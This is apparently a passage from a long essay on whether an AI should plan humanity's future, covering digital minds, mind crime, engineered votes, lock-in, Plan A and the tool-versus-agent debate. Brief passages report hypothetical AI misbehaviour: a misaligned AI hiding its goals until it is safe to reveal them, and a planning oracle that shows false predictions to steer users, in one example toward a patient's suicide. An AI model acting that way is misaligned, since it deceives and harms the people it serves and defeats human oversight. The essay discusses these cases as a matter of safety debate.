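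Engineers build things that last longer than any test by ageing materials artificially, testing parts separately and copying structures that have stood for a century. These methods would probably work quite well for a single energy collector. They work less well for predicting how thousands of parts will interact. If a plan depends on 1,000 interactions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of going as predicted, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Spares and safety margins improve these odds, but mainly against failures that somebody has thought of. Unlike physical parts such as mirrors, people also change their behaviour because of the plan they live under.

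### What people decide on behalf of new minds

Anyone who approves a plan to create 10 billion digital minds decides whether those minds will exist, how many there will be, what they will want and whether they can suffer. Parents also decide whether to have a child, but they have little control over what the child will grow up to want.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could differ from people far more than people differ from each other. On fast hardware, for instance, they could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, 10 billion digital minds would live through 10 trillion years of experience each calendar year, compared with 8 billion for all the people alive today. If only 0.1% of that time were miserable, it would add up to 10 billion years of misery, more than the total experience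 of all living people in the same year.

Digital minds could also have wants that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of wanting at least fourteen stars to exist and wanting somebody to press a certain red button once. An AI that scores futures by how well they satisfy their inhabitants' wants could therefore design inhabitants who want whatever its plan supplies. These inhabitants would be much like the easily pleased judges that Christiano worried about.

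Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. If such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would give them all resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which the new minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They think this could be more than 90% as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as humans keeping everything, because 0.01% of the Sun's output is nearly 2 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. They admit that it would be difficult to make the arrangement last once humans are a tiny minority.

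*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the EA Forum, criticizes the original paper's argument for failing to distinguish one mind with an exceptionally strong claim from a great many minds with ordinary claims. The distinction matters for anyone reviewing a plan, because a limit on the number of minds addresses a huge population of ordinary minds but not a single mind whose claims outweigh everyone else's.

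Philosophers have long disputed whether there is any duty to create happy minds. Some follow Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version of that view, not creating the 10 billion doesn't wrong them. Others would consider a future without them a catastrophic waste. The two sides disagree less about bad lives, since many people who see no duty to create happy minds still think it wrong to create miserable ones.

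Asking the new minds afterwards whether they approve of having been created may not settle the matter. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman say that people should design AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created. But they also say that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because a designer can build in the approval. Built-in approval would not be evidence that the mind's life was going well.

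### Artificial suffering and the case for waiting

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. There is no good theory of consciousness, nor any account of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. Research could justify lifting the ban early or extending it. A settlement plan started in 2026 would reach its first irreversible step in 2038, 12 years before the ban was due to end.

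Metzinger also looks for ways to design minds that cannot suffer. He lists four conditions that he thinks any being must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. If he is right, a planner could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four, but somebody would need to know how to recognise the conditions in a machine. He admits that the research needed to learn this might itself produce the first artificial suffering. There may also be a financial incentive to build systems that suffer, because suffering that a system can't switch off could be an effective way to make it learn.

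*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that the proposed moratorium is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error, meaning that it treats something as a kind of thing it is not. If the objection is that machines are not the sort of thing that can suffer, it depends on a theory of consciousness, which Metzinger says nobody has. A stronger objection is that delay would be a loss if the new minds would have had wonderful lives. That loss looks bearable for a 200-year programme, which could build its energy collectors first and still have most of two centuries left for the minds.

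A milder approach lets the research go ahead under conditions. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, warn that people could create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer. They propose five principles, which more than 100 experts backed in an open letter (Taipei Times, 2025). Under these principles, organisations should prioritise research on understanding and assessing consciousness, limit the development of conscious systems, proceed in phases, share their findings with the public and avoid misleading claims about what they have made. In its *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, PRISM adopts them as a guide for any organisation whose work could lead to conscious machines.

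Proceeding in phases is hard to reconcile with a plan that sets the number of minds at 10 billion in advance. A cautious developer might create a hundred, study them for some years and then decide whether to make more. To allow for this, the plan's author would have to leave the later numbers blank, along with everything that depends on them.

### Mind crime

Restrictions on creating minds usually assume that people will know when it happens. Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for cases in which an AI does moral harm through its own thinking, for example because its simulations contain beings who suffer. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, this could be a catastrophe even if nothing outside the AI's confined environment were affected. An AI that only answers questions (an "oracle") could therefore commit mind crime just as one that acts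 independently in the world (a "sovereign") could.

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) explains how an AI might create people by accident. An AI that tries to predict people looks for the model that best explains what they do, including why they talk about having experiences. The most accurate model may be a simulation so detailed that it is a person, though not necessarily the same person as the one being predicted. The AI might try trillions of such models, and each would die when the AI discarded it.

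An AI is more likely to create minds by simulating them when it plans for new kinds of minds than when it plans for people. Traffic engineers can predict traffic on a busy motorway from averages, without simulating what each driver is thinking. Nobody has such averages for a mind of a new design, so the surest way for an AI to learn how such a mind would live may be to run it. A sufficiently exact simulation of a digital mind may be that mind, if consciousness depends on the right computation and not on what carries it out, as Bostrom and Shulman believe.

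If the AI compares 1,000 versions of its plan and simulates all 10 billion inhabitants in each, it will have created 10 trillion minds before it submits the plan. A review before the plan is carried out would come too late for them, even if the reviewers rejected it. Attempts to work out what humanity would want on reflection run a similar risk. An article on mind crime at LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky published much of his work, warns against asking an AI what people would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, because answering could easily involve simulating those people.

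Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI applies to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else. A 0 guarantees that the model is not a person, while a 1 means only that it might be. A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, because the AI could then run no models. A useful test must return 0 for some models good enough to predict human beings, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test. LessWrong's later account describes him as pessimistic about finding one in time. It also mentions the option of a limited AI that does not model other minds, but such an AI could hardly plan a society of minds.

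Yudkowsky told a commenter that even a capable AI asked to devise the test would first have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious, which is the ability it lacks. He was also unconvinced that an AI clever enough to simulate people would be clever enough not to. A young AI might simulate people by accident while modelling its own programmers, and nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still be sentient.

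Planning today probably contains no such minds, which is the best reply to these concerns. An efficient model may work with a spread of possibilities and never consider one exact person, according to the LessWrong article on mind crime. Current systems plan largely by writing text, and a language model can predict that villagers will object to a dam without simulating a villager. There is also no obvious reason to think that the citizens' assembly simulated by Mazeika and colleagues contained conscious citizens. The system running a simulation might still be conscious itself, since Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether present AIs are conscious to some degree. The reply also weakens as models become more detailed, because even an efficient model may contain enough computation resembling a person to be conscious, according to the same article.

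Permission would therefore have to come before the most detailed simulations, not just before construction. People could limit how closely an AI models any individual, or require it to ask before running a mind of a new design. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulators may need to monitor the private thought of AIs. For privately owned computers, they imagine a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else it saw. But the inspector would need to recognize whether a simulation was a person, so it would need a test very like Yudkowsky's.

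### Approvers made by the plan

Suppose the settlement's 10 billion minds were designed to want it to go ahead, and each has a vote. If all 8 billion humans vote against the plan, it still wins with about 56% of the vote.

A plan's backers can win a vote by creating minds that favor the plan only if those minds exist before the vote. They could create them as a workforce or a pilot project and ask for approval later. Requiring a bigger majority does not help much, because the backers also choose how many minds to make. If a plan needs a share t of the vote and all 8 billion humans oppose it, the backers need 8t/(1 − t) billion new minds to vote for it, which is 16 billion for a two-thirds majority and 72 billion for 90%. Software is easy enough to copy that this is a modest obstacle.

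Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They don't think either measure has to be prejudiced against machines. Under two of their principles, beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A restriction is fair if people would also accept it for humans who could multiply in the same way. If a billionaire could produce a million adult copies of himself the night before an election, hardly anyone would think each copy should have a full vote.

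Shulman and Bostrom suggest that somebody who makes copies of himself might have to share his vote with them. This rule would work well for the settlement if only a few people created the new minds. A consortium of a million people and all the minds they made would have a million votes between them, and would lose heavily. But if humanity as a whole counts as the creator, the 18 billion people and new minds would share 8 billion votes, or four-ninths of a vote each, and the new minds would win by the same proportion as before. If the creator is an AI without a vote, its creations would get no votes either, which does deny them political standing.

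A set of copies could also count as one voter. Bostrom and Shulman allow that closely related AIs might share rights and responsibilities. Ten billion copies of 1,000 original minds would then have 1,000 votes, but a designer could get around the rule by making each copy slightly different. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds parts of their list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though Bostrom and Shulman were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it no longer fits. Voting is a good example, because it requires a way to decide what counts as one person.

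A simpler rule is that only those who exist before a plan creates any new minds can vote on whether it should create them. In the example, the plan would lose by 8 billion votes to none. This would not discriminate against machines, because humans don't vote on their own conception either. The new minds could still have legal protection from their first moment and a full vote on everything decided afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. But people might agree to 10 billion miners this year and find ten years later that the miners all support a scheme nobody had mentioned. To close this loophole, voters would have to approve what the minds will want as well as how many there will be.

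One could also refuse to count support that a designer has built in. A vote is evidence about a plan's quality only if the voter is less likely to support a bad plan than a good one. A mind that would approve either provides no such evidence, though it may still have interests that deserve protection. But many people would like to use the same technique for their own benefit. Shulman and Bostrom consider making new minds that reliably support the rights and property of existing humans, and ask whether there is something wrong with engineering consent in this way. Anyone who rejects the 10 billion votes for the settlement has to explain why votes engineered to favor human privileges should count. One possible answer is that minds should be able to change their views after they have lived for a while, whichever side their designers were on, though this would make humans somewhat less secure.

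Limiting how fast new minds are created would give people time to see how they turn out. If the number created each year were capped at 1% of existing voters, and the human population stayed at 8 billion, the new minds would take about 70 years to become a majority. Humans could stop the process at any point before then. Such a limit, combined with a vote by existing people on how many minds to create and how to design them, seems the most promising arrangement because it doesn't leave the new minds as a permanent underclass.

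It also means that humans will eventually lose the ability to stop the plan by voting. Requiring a double majority, of humans and of new minds, would protect both groups from being outvoted, but minds built to love the settlement would then block any change to it. Under either system, the choice of what the minds will want could become irreversible long before the last energy collector is in place.

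## Whether any complete plan for the future should be adopted

Irreversible choices are a reason to distrust a complete plan, but they can also be a reason to want one, because people without a plan make such choices too, often without noticing. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI better than the best people at everything, offered to settle the whole future. The case for accepting rests on four claims: the transition to superintelligence will be too fast for people to decide things as they come up; its problems affect one another, so nobody can solve them separately; countries and companies acting alone will reach a result they all dislike; and the AI can foresee more than any earlier planner.

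### The case for a complete plan

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that by default there won't be time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028, as he said in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Others doubt that the world would change so quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't.

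A fast transition wouldn't clearly favour a complete plan. People would have less time to check its 40 million pages, and they may be able to slow the transition down, as Kokotajlo recommends. Speed is a good reason to decide some things early, such as how to stop a dangerous project, but not to decide everything.

The claim that problems interact is harder to dispute. More computing power would help researchers make AI safe, for example, but it would also make the race to develop AI much faster if an international agreement to slow development collapsed. Anyone who dealt with only one of these effects could make the other worse. But long plans tend to fail at such interactions, because each one carries a small chance of error and those chances add up over a thousand interactions. Planners should therefore consider the problems together and should not expect their first solution to last.

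Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example of the trouble with countries acting alone. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would grow about ninefold in ten years, or (2.5/2)^10. Neither country could safely let the other get so far ahead, so both might grow at a reckless speed that neither wanted. An agreement to limit growth would help, but it would settle only how fast the economies grow, much as the nuclear arms treaties limited warheads without settling how Americans or Russians should live.

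Nobody knows how far ahead a superintelligence could predict, and predicting further than every earlier planner might not be enough for a 200-year plan. Suppose errors in a forecast of society double every year. An AI with starting data 1,000 times as accurate as anyone else's could forecast only about ten years further, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Many things are easier to predict than society, such as how much power an energy collector will produce. The AI could also correct its course along the way instead of predicting everything in advance. But it would then keep making new decisions for 200 years, and the people who approved the plan would have chosen a decision-maker rather than a fixed course of action.

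All four claims could be true without justifying a complete plan, because they are about getting through the transition. A plan that also settles how many minds will exist in year 200, and how they will live, requires someone to already know what a good future is like.

### Utopias and their later readers

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that anybody knows what a perfect society would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that people in every generation have been confident that they knew, and wrong in ways their descendants found obvious. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers censor poetry and take the children of the guardian class from their mothers, so that no parent knows which child is theirs. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), citizens keep slaves in gold chains and need permission to travel.

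A superintelligence might write a better plan than Thomas More did in *Utopia*. It could consider far more objections than he did, and it wouldn't need to defend the customs of its own social class. But it would learn about values largely from what people have written so far, and it would have to work out which of today's convictions are wrong, as More's acceptance of slavery was. People's later approval of the plan would not show that it had worked this out correctly, because the plan itself might have led them to approve.

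The argument from past utopias also assumes that values improve over time rather than merely change. A medieval monk would probably dislike a modern city, but that doesn't make the city a mistake. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares says that moral progress is real and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for good 2,000 years ago. A commenter replies that the present is better than Rome by the commenter's own standards, and that the present itself has no separate standard. That reply weakens the claim that our descendants will know better, but it doesn't give us special authority to decide for them.

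### What a planner cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy uses. Much of that knowledge is about particular places and moments, such as which ship has spare room this week, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. Prices let others benefit from it anyway. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers around the world use less tin, though few of them have heard of the mine.

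Some of the knowledge a planner needs is out of reach only because of human limits, and an AI with sensors in every ship and factory could gather far more of it than any ministry. In a 1967 essay, the Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second, and he called the market an old-fashioned computing device. But no sensor can collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as whether people will like living in orbit, which they find out by living there. A superintelligence would also be planning for a society full of other AIs. If a million of them were as clever as the planner and made their own plans, it would be about as badly placed as a human ministry planning for humans. It could avoid this problem by having no rivals, but then the plan would depend on a monopoly of power.

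Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, raised a different objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, also published in 1945. People who rebuild a whole society at once can't learn from the result, because they have changed too many things to tell which change caused which effect. Rulers who attempt this also come to treat complaints as obstruction. An AI could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time in a simulation, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation, and greater intelligence would reduce that problem without removing it.

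In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically. A predictor that knew today what it would discover next year would have discovered it already. He explicitly applied this argument to calculating machines as well as scientists, so it also applies to a superintelligence. A superintelligence might predict what people who think more slowly will discover, but a 200-year plan also has to allow for what the superintelligence and its successors will discover, which it can't know at the start. It would have to stop learning, ignore what it learned, or revise the plan.

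### Errors that nobody can undo

Lock-in is a state of the world that later people can no longer change. Past regimes rarely achieved it because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, officials disobeyed, and foreign armies invaded. In a 2022 essay, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles. An AI doesn't age, and it can keep many exact copies of its goals and compare them to correct any drift. AIs could also do the work of officials and police, and a regime that controlled the whole solar system would face no foreign armies.

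This objection to a complete plan depends less on human weakness than any other, and it grows stronger as the planner becomes more capable. Human planners made many mistakes but lacked the power to make them permanent. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer, but each could last for billions of years.

A locked-in plan can be better than a correctable one. Suppose a locked-in plan has a 5% chance of a flaw that would make the next 10,000 years terrible. The expected number of terrible years is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. Suppose an open society has a 20% chance each century of making a terrible mistake that takes 50 years to correct. Over the same period, it can expect 100 × 0.2 × 50 = 1,000 terrible years, so the locked-in plan does better. But if people learned from their mistakes and the chance fell to 5% a century, the open society could expect only 250 terrible years and would do better.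 The comparison therefore depends on whether later people get better at avoiding mistakes, and on whether the chance of a flaw in the locked-in plan is 5% or 50%. Nobody has a track record with such plans, so accepting the low figure would mostly mean trusting the planner.

Refusing every plan would not ensure that the future stays open, because lock-in can also happen without a planner. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader imagines a believer who tells an AI assistant to keep him faithful to his religion. Others copy him to prove their devotion, and the practice spreads until whole communities can no longer change their minds. Another reader expects this to stay rare and suggests a general rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up.

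### Piecemeal engineering, the long reflection and viatopia

Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering". He thought reformers should look for the most urgent evils, change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and watch what happens. This works well when people can survive a mistake and notice it in time. Neither is certain with advanced AI. Kokotajlo points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that an AI with bad goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. MacAskill objects that reformers will face many huge problems at once and need some way to choose among them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and improve coordination. Dealing with whatever is most urgent might favour quick gains over the long run.

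The long reflection, an idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is a pause before the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring that future about. Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in 2021 that only something like a strong world government could hold everybody back for so long, and that such a government might never want the period to end. Soares would prefer a short reflection if a short one is enough, and thinks it could take little calendar time if AIs or people running on computers did much of the thinking. A shorter reflection would ease Hanson's worry, but one that AIs complete in a week is close to coherent extrapolated volition, and its result may depend just as much on which procedure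 is chosen.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of something more general, which he calls viatopia. It is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but does know that a good education will help. The idea builds on John Rawls's "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's provisional list of societal primary goods has five entries:

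- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the means to profit from trade
- little danger of a catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people get what they value, and the whole arrangement should be hard for anyone to overturn.

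Some of these goods are less neutral than they look. A community that wants to live simply may not want abundance or advanced technology, and may find its way of life harder to maintain because of them. Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection to Rawls in 1973. The final condition is also in tension with the others, because an arrangement that nobody can easily overturn is itself a mild form of lock-in. MacAskill could reply that locking in an arrangement doesn't determine what people do within it. That seems right for rules against coups or nuclear war, but less so for rules about which arguments are better.

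Keeping options open also favors some people's values over others'. In the earlier voting example, leaving the solar system alone for 1,000 years gave Chen exactly what she wanted and disappointed Anna and Boris. People who think there is a duty to create happy minds would consider those 1,000 years a terrible loss, and people who think nobody should ever build such minds would resent leaving that option open. The same commenter on Soares's essay writes, "There is no neutral procedure." But the commenter also thinks people can accept this, choose a procedure that is good by their own standards, and admit that they used those standards.

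Delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million more deaths, equal to 7.5% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of everybody dying by more than 7.5 percentage points. That threshold is much lower if future generations count as well, or if weaker AI can find most of the cures in the meantime.

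A pause can also end badly. Alexander notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would probably keep improving during a pause until a small group could build a dangerous AI on unmonitored hardware. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also remain possible. He concludes that people should plan for a delay of decades, not centuries.

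### "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", the most detailed plan of this kind so far. It makes its recommendation through a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told the legal news site Lawfare that many ambitious proposals prove unworkable once somebody thinks through how they would unfold. He calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and thinks that people who expect to muddle through should have to do it too.

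Plan A sets out a very specific path. The United States and China begin their agreement in 2029. They trace about 98.5% of the world's AI chips through sales records and visible data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. Companies publish how they train their models. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, and in the middle of the decade they stop at AIs that match top human experts. Those AIs then work on how to make a superintelligence safe. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the other country's forces can reach them. If the deal collapsed, both would destroy their new computing power so that neither could use it to race.

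The agreement also limits growth in robots and computing power to a factor of four each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, reports an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032, with permits trading at about $200,000 each. Hayek would have disliked the cap but might have approved of the permits, since their price rather than an official would determine who got the robots. The reviewer suspects that the price is too low and sees no obvious basis for dividing the total between the two countries.

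Plan A leaves much else open. The pause at human level can last as long as safety requires, companies and countries choose different values for their AIs, and each government regulates its own industry. Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the British government, still objected that any big advance plan for a subject as broad as AI and the economy comes to resemble central planning and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that the plan would give people ten more years to experiment and would let outsiders see the results. The argument about timing is good, since nobody can learn much by trial and error in a few months. Krier's concern still applies to the global caps, because an error in those would affect every country at once.

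Leaving a decision to later people helps them only if they have some way to make it, and Plan A may not give them one for the important question of what to ban. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay, argues that the plan lets countries see each other's research and destroy each other's computers but gives them no procedure for agreeing on bans. In the story, the outcome depends on a majority of nations weighted by bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling cases one by one would still be an improvement. But a country that had put its data centres within its rival's reach would probably want to know how the two would settle a disagreement.

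The plan's history suggests why later changes matter. Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo said he wished the story had America regulate its own companies before approaching China. He and his colleagues have also run about ten role-playing exercises that started from something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the roughly 90 that didn't, but a few still ended in disaster. In one, the players made AI safe, but the American president became a dictator and then divided the world with China's leader. The team estimates a 5 to 20% chance that governments adopt anything like Plan A, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

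People also cannot undo every step of such a plan. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that once companies have published their research, nobody can make it secret again. In the plan, around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to make ordinary policy. This is meant to prevent a coup or a nuclear war, but people might find it very hard to take that power back.

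The epilogue comes closest to fixing an end state, because it gives people permanent, tradable claims to resources in space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) objects that the rich would buy up the claims, as a few people did with shares in Russian state companies in the 1990s, and that the wealth people had when advanced AI arrived would shape the universe forever. Since energy would determine how long a mind could keep running, someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The essay suggests first sharing out only the region within 1,000 light-years, then using some later process for the next 1,000 light-years, and so on. If resources were spread evenly, the second region would hold seven times as much as the first, so most resources would still be available after people had seen what went wrong. One of the epilogue's creators replied in the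 *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion that it was meant as a concrete sketch, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs by then.

### Fixing a destination or keeping correction possible

How much of a plan people can change later matters more than how detailed it is. Plan A specifies chip inspections and robot permits in detail, but a government could end either within a year. The rule "Everybody owns their galaxies forever" is short, but it could bind people for billions of years.

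The plan to settle the solar system fixes the number of digital minds at 10 billion and determines what they will be like. Somebody could instead ask the same AI for a plan that people could correct along the way. That plan would proceed in phases, leave the later numbers blank, and state which results would count as failure and who could then stop the programme. It too could run to 40 million pages, most of them about what to do when something goes wrong. A superintelligence's foresight would be just as useful, and people would lose much less if it turned out to be wrong.

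Even a plan of this kind has to make a few things permanent, or at least very hard to change. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives as one way to keep options open, and a ban on dictatorship would do little good if a dictator could repeal it. The case for making a rule permanent is strongest when later people would lose many other choices without it. A rule against seizing all the world's computing power meets that standard, but permanent ownership of galaxies and a fixed total of 10 billion minds do not.

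## What counts as approving a plan

Even a plan that people can correct along the way needs somebody's permission to begin, and it is easy to get permission that means very little. Imagine a world assembly votes for the settlement plan after watching a ten-minute film about energy collectors. The film doesn't mention the 10 billion digital minds. It would be odd to say the delegates approved of the minds.

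### The conditions of approval

An approver is a person or body that must consent before a plan may go ahead. Their yes counts as approval only if they have seen an adequate preview of the plan, understand it, and are free to refuse, and if the builders then do what the preview described. Consent to surgery has similar conditions. A patient has not consented to an operation if they signed the form while half asleep, or if the surgeon removed a different organ from the one they agreed to.

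A preview is a description of a plan and its expected results that people see before anything happens. It has to leave out nearly everything. A 400-page preview of the settlement plan would have room for one of every 100,000 pages in the full plan. A reasonable test is whether anything missing from the preview would have changed the approver's answer. By that test, the preview could probably omit the colour of the collectors but not the existence of the minds.

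Whoever writes the preview must therefore know what the approver cares about. *Superintelligence 15* points out a problem with this if the author is an AI. An AI that understood people's values perfectly would hardly need to ask them, while one that unknowingly misunderstood those values wouldn't think to mention the feature that people would hate. A preview helps most when the AI is unsure whether a feature would bother people.

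An approver can also read a good preview without understanding it. A delegate who understood the settlement plan could explain, for instance, what would happen to the minds if the collectors produced only half the expected power. It is hard to say whether people could understand a plan that well if they could not have written it.

A plan can gradually remove an approver's freedom to refuse, even without force or bribery. If pilot collectors supply a third of the world's electricity by year 11, rejecting the plan in year 12 would cause blackouts. To preserve the choice, the builders would have to keep the old power stations running until after the vote, and the plan would have to include what happens if it is rejected.

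The last condition is that people do what the approver agreed to. Since any 200-year plan will need changes, the approver also has to say how far the builders may depart from it. Replacing one alloy with another presumably needs no new vote, but changing what the minds will want does.

Several other procedures can be mistaken for approval, including notification and auditing. A government that posts a leaflet about the first launch to every household has notified people, but their responses can't stop the launch. An auditor may report that the radiation figures for year 80 are wrong, and the launch may still go ahead on schedule. An audit can make approval much better informed, but it doesn't replace the approver's decision.

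A rubber stamp is harder to recognise, because the approver has the formal power to refuse but never would. Suppose one plan in five is bad. If an approver passes 99% of all plans, good or bad, one in five of the approved plans will also be bad. An approver who passes 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones cuts that share to about 8%. The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of approver, since somebody who says yes nearly every time may just be seeing good plans. Airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags and counting how many the screeners miss. People could similarly test the approvers of a world plan by giving them plans with a deliberate flaw.

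### The debate over an AI that only displays plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records his example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not act to maximise any quantity. It displays a route, which the driver can follow, change or ignore.

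Karnofsky thought that a far more capable AI could work in the same way. It would calculate which action scores highest on some measure, given its data, and then summarise the calculation in a form that people could use. The summary would include the action, what would probably happen along the way and other actions that would score well. Users could ask for predictions for different dates or under different assumptions. In Bostrom's terms, this AI would be a kind of oracle, and it would output only a preview.

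Yudkowsky replied the same year that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design, because somebody has to write a program that chooses what to display, and the program needs a standard for choosing. One possible standard is how accurate the user's beliefs about the plan will become. An AI with that standard is already trying to change part of the world, the user's mind. If the standard is how good the final outcome will be, the AI may display something false because people who believe it will act in a way that leads to a better outcome.

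A commenter gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The AI only displayed text, and its prediction came true.

He also doubted that anyone could display a superhuman plan in a form that people could judge. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't confirm just by thinking that the protein will fold as predicted. The planner also wouldn't be a simple program like a map. It took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's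 Cube from any position. An AI that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, so its builders would face most of the safety problems they would face with an agent.

These objections show that displaying plans is not automatically safe, but they don't show that it doesn't help. Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and complained mainly that Karnofsky treated it as the obvious one. He also admitted that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in saying it precisely. The conditions of approval give at least part of an answer. Google Maps easily meets these conditions because a driver can see where a route goes, knows the town and can turn off at any junction, whereas a settlement plan whose engineers can't see the purpose of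 their instructions does not meet them.

Events since 2012 have partly supported both men. Companies first built very capable chatbots that mostly answered questions, which suggests Karnofsky was right that an AI can have great ability without acting by itself. They then gave the same models the means to act. Yudkowsky had expected something like this because most software already runs without human approval. A car corrects a skid without the driver's permission because human advice would come too late or take too much effort to get.

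A forum user called Eli has sketched a planning oracle meant to answer Yudkowsky's objections. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the AI asks about anything unclear. It then generates perhaps millions of plans, simulates each one, and ranks the results using a model of the user. The user can explore the best plans at any timescale, with simple explanations and, if necessary, whole textbooks on fields the AI had to invent. The AI also points out the consequences most likely to upset the user. Eli imagines large teams spending a very long time in these simulations.

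Eli proposes that the AI rank plans by how much the user would actually like them. Eli nearly wrote that it should rank them by how likely the user was to approve them, but noticed that this could favor a flawed plan. If 1,000 sound plans each have a 60% chance of approval, and one flawed plan reads so well that its chance is 95%, the AI would rank the flawed plan first. Ranking by what the user would like works only if the AI's model of the user is accurate, and any important value missing from the model would also be missing from the AI's warnings. Eli therefore suggests choosing reversible plans where possible.

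### The Last Judge

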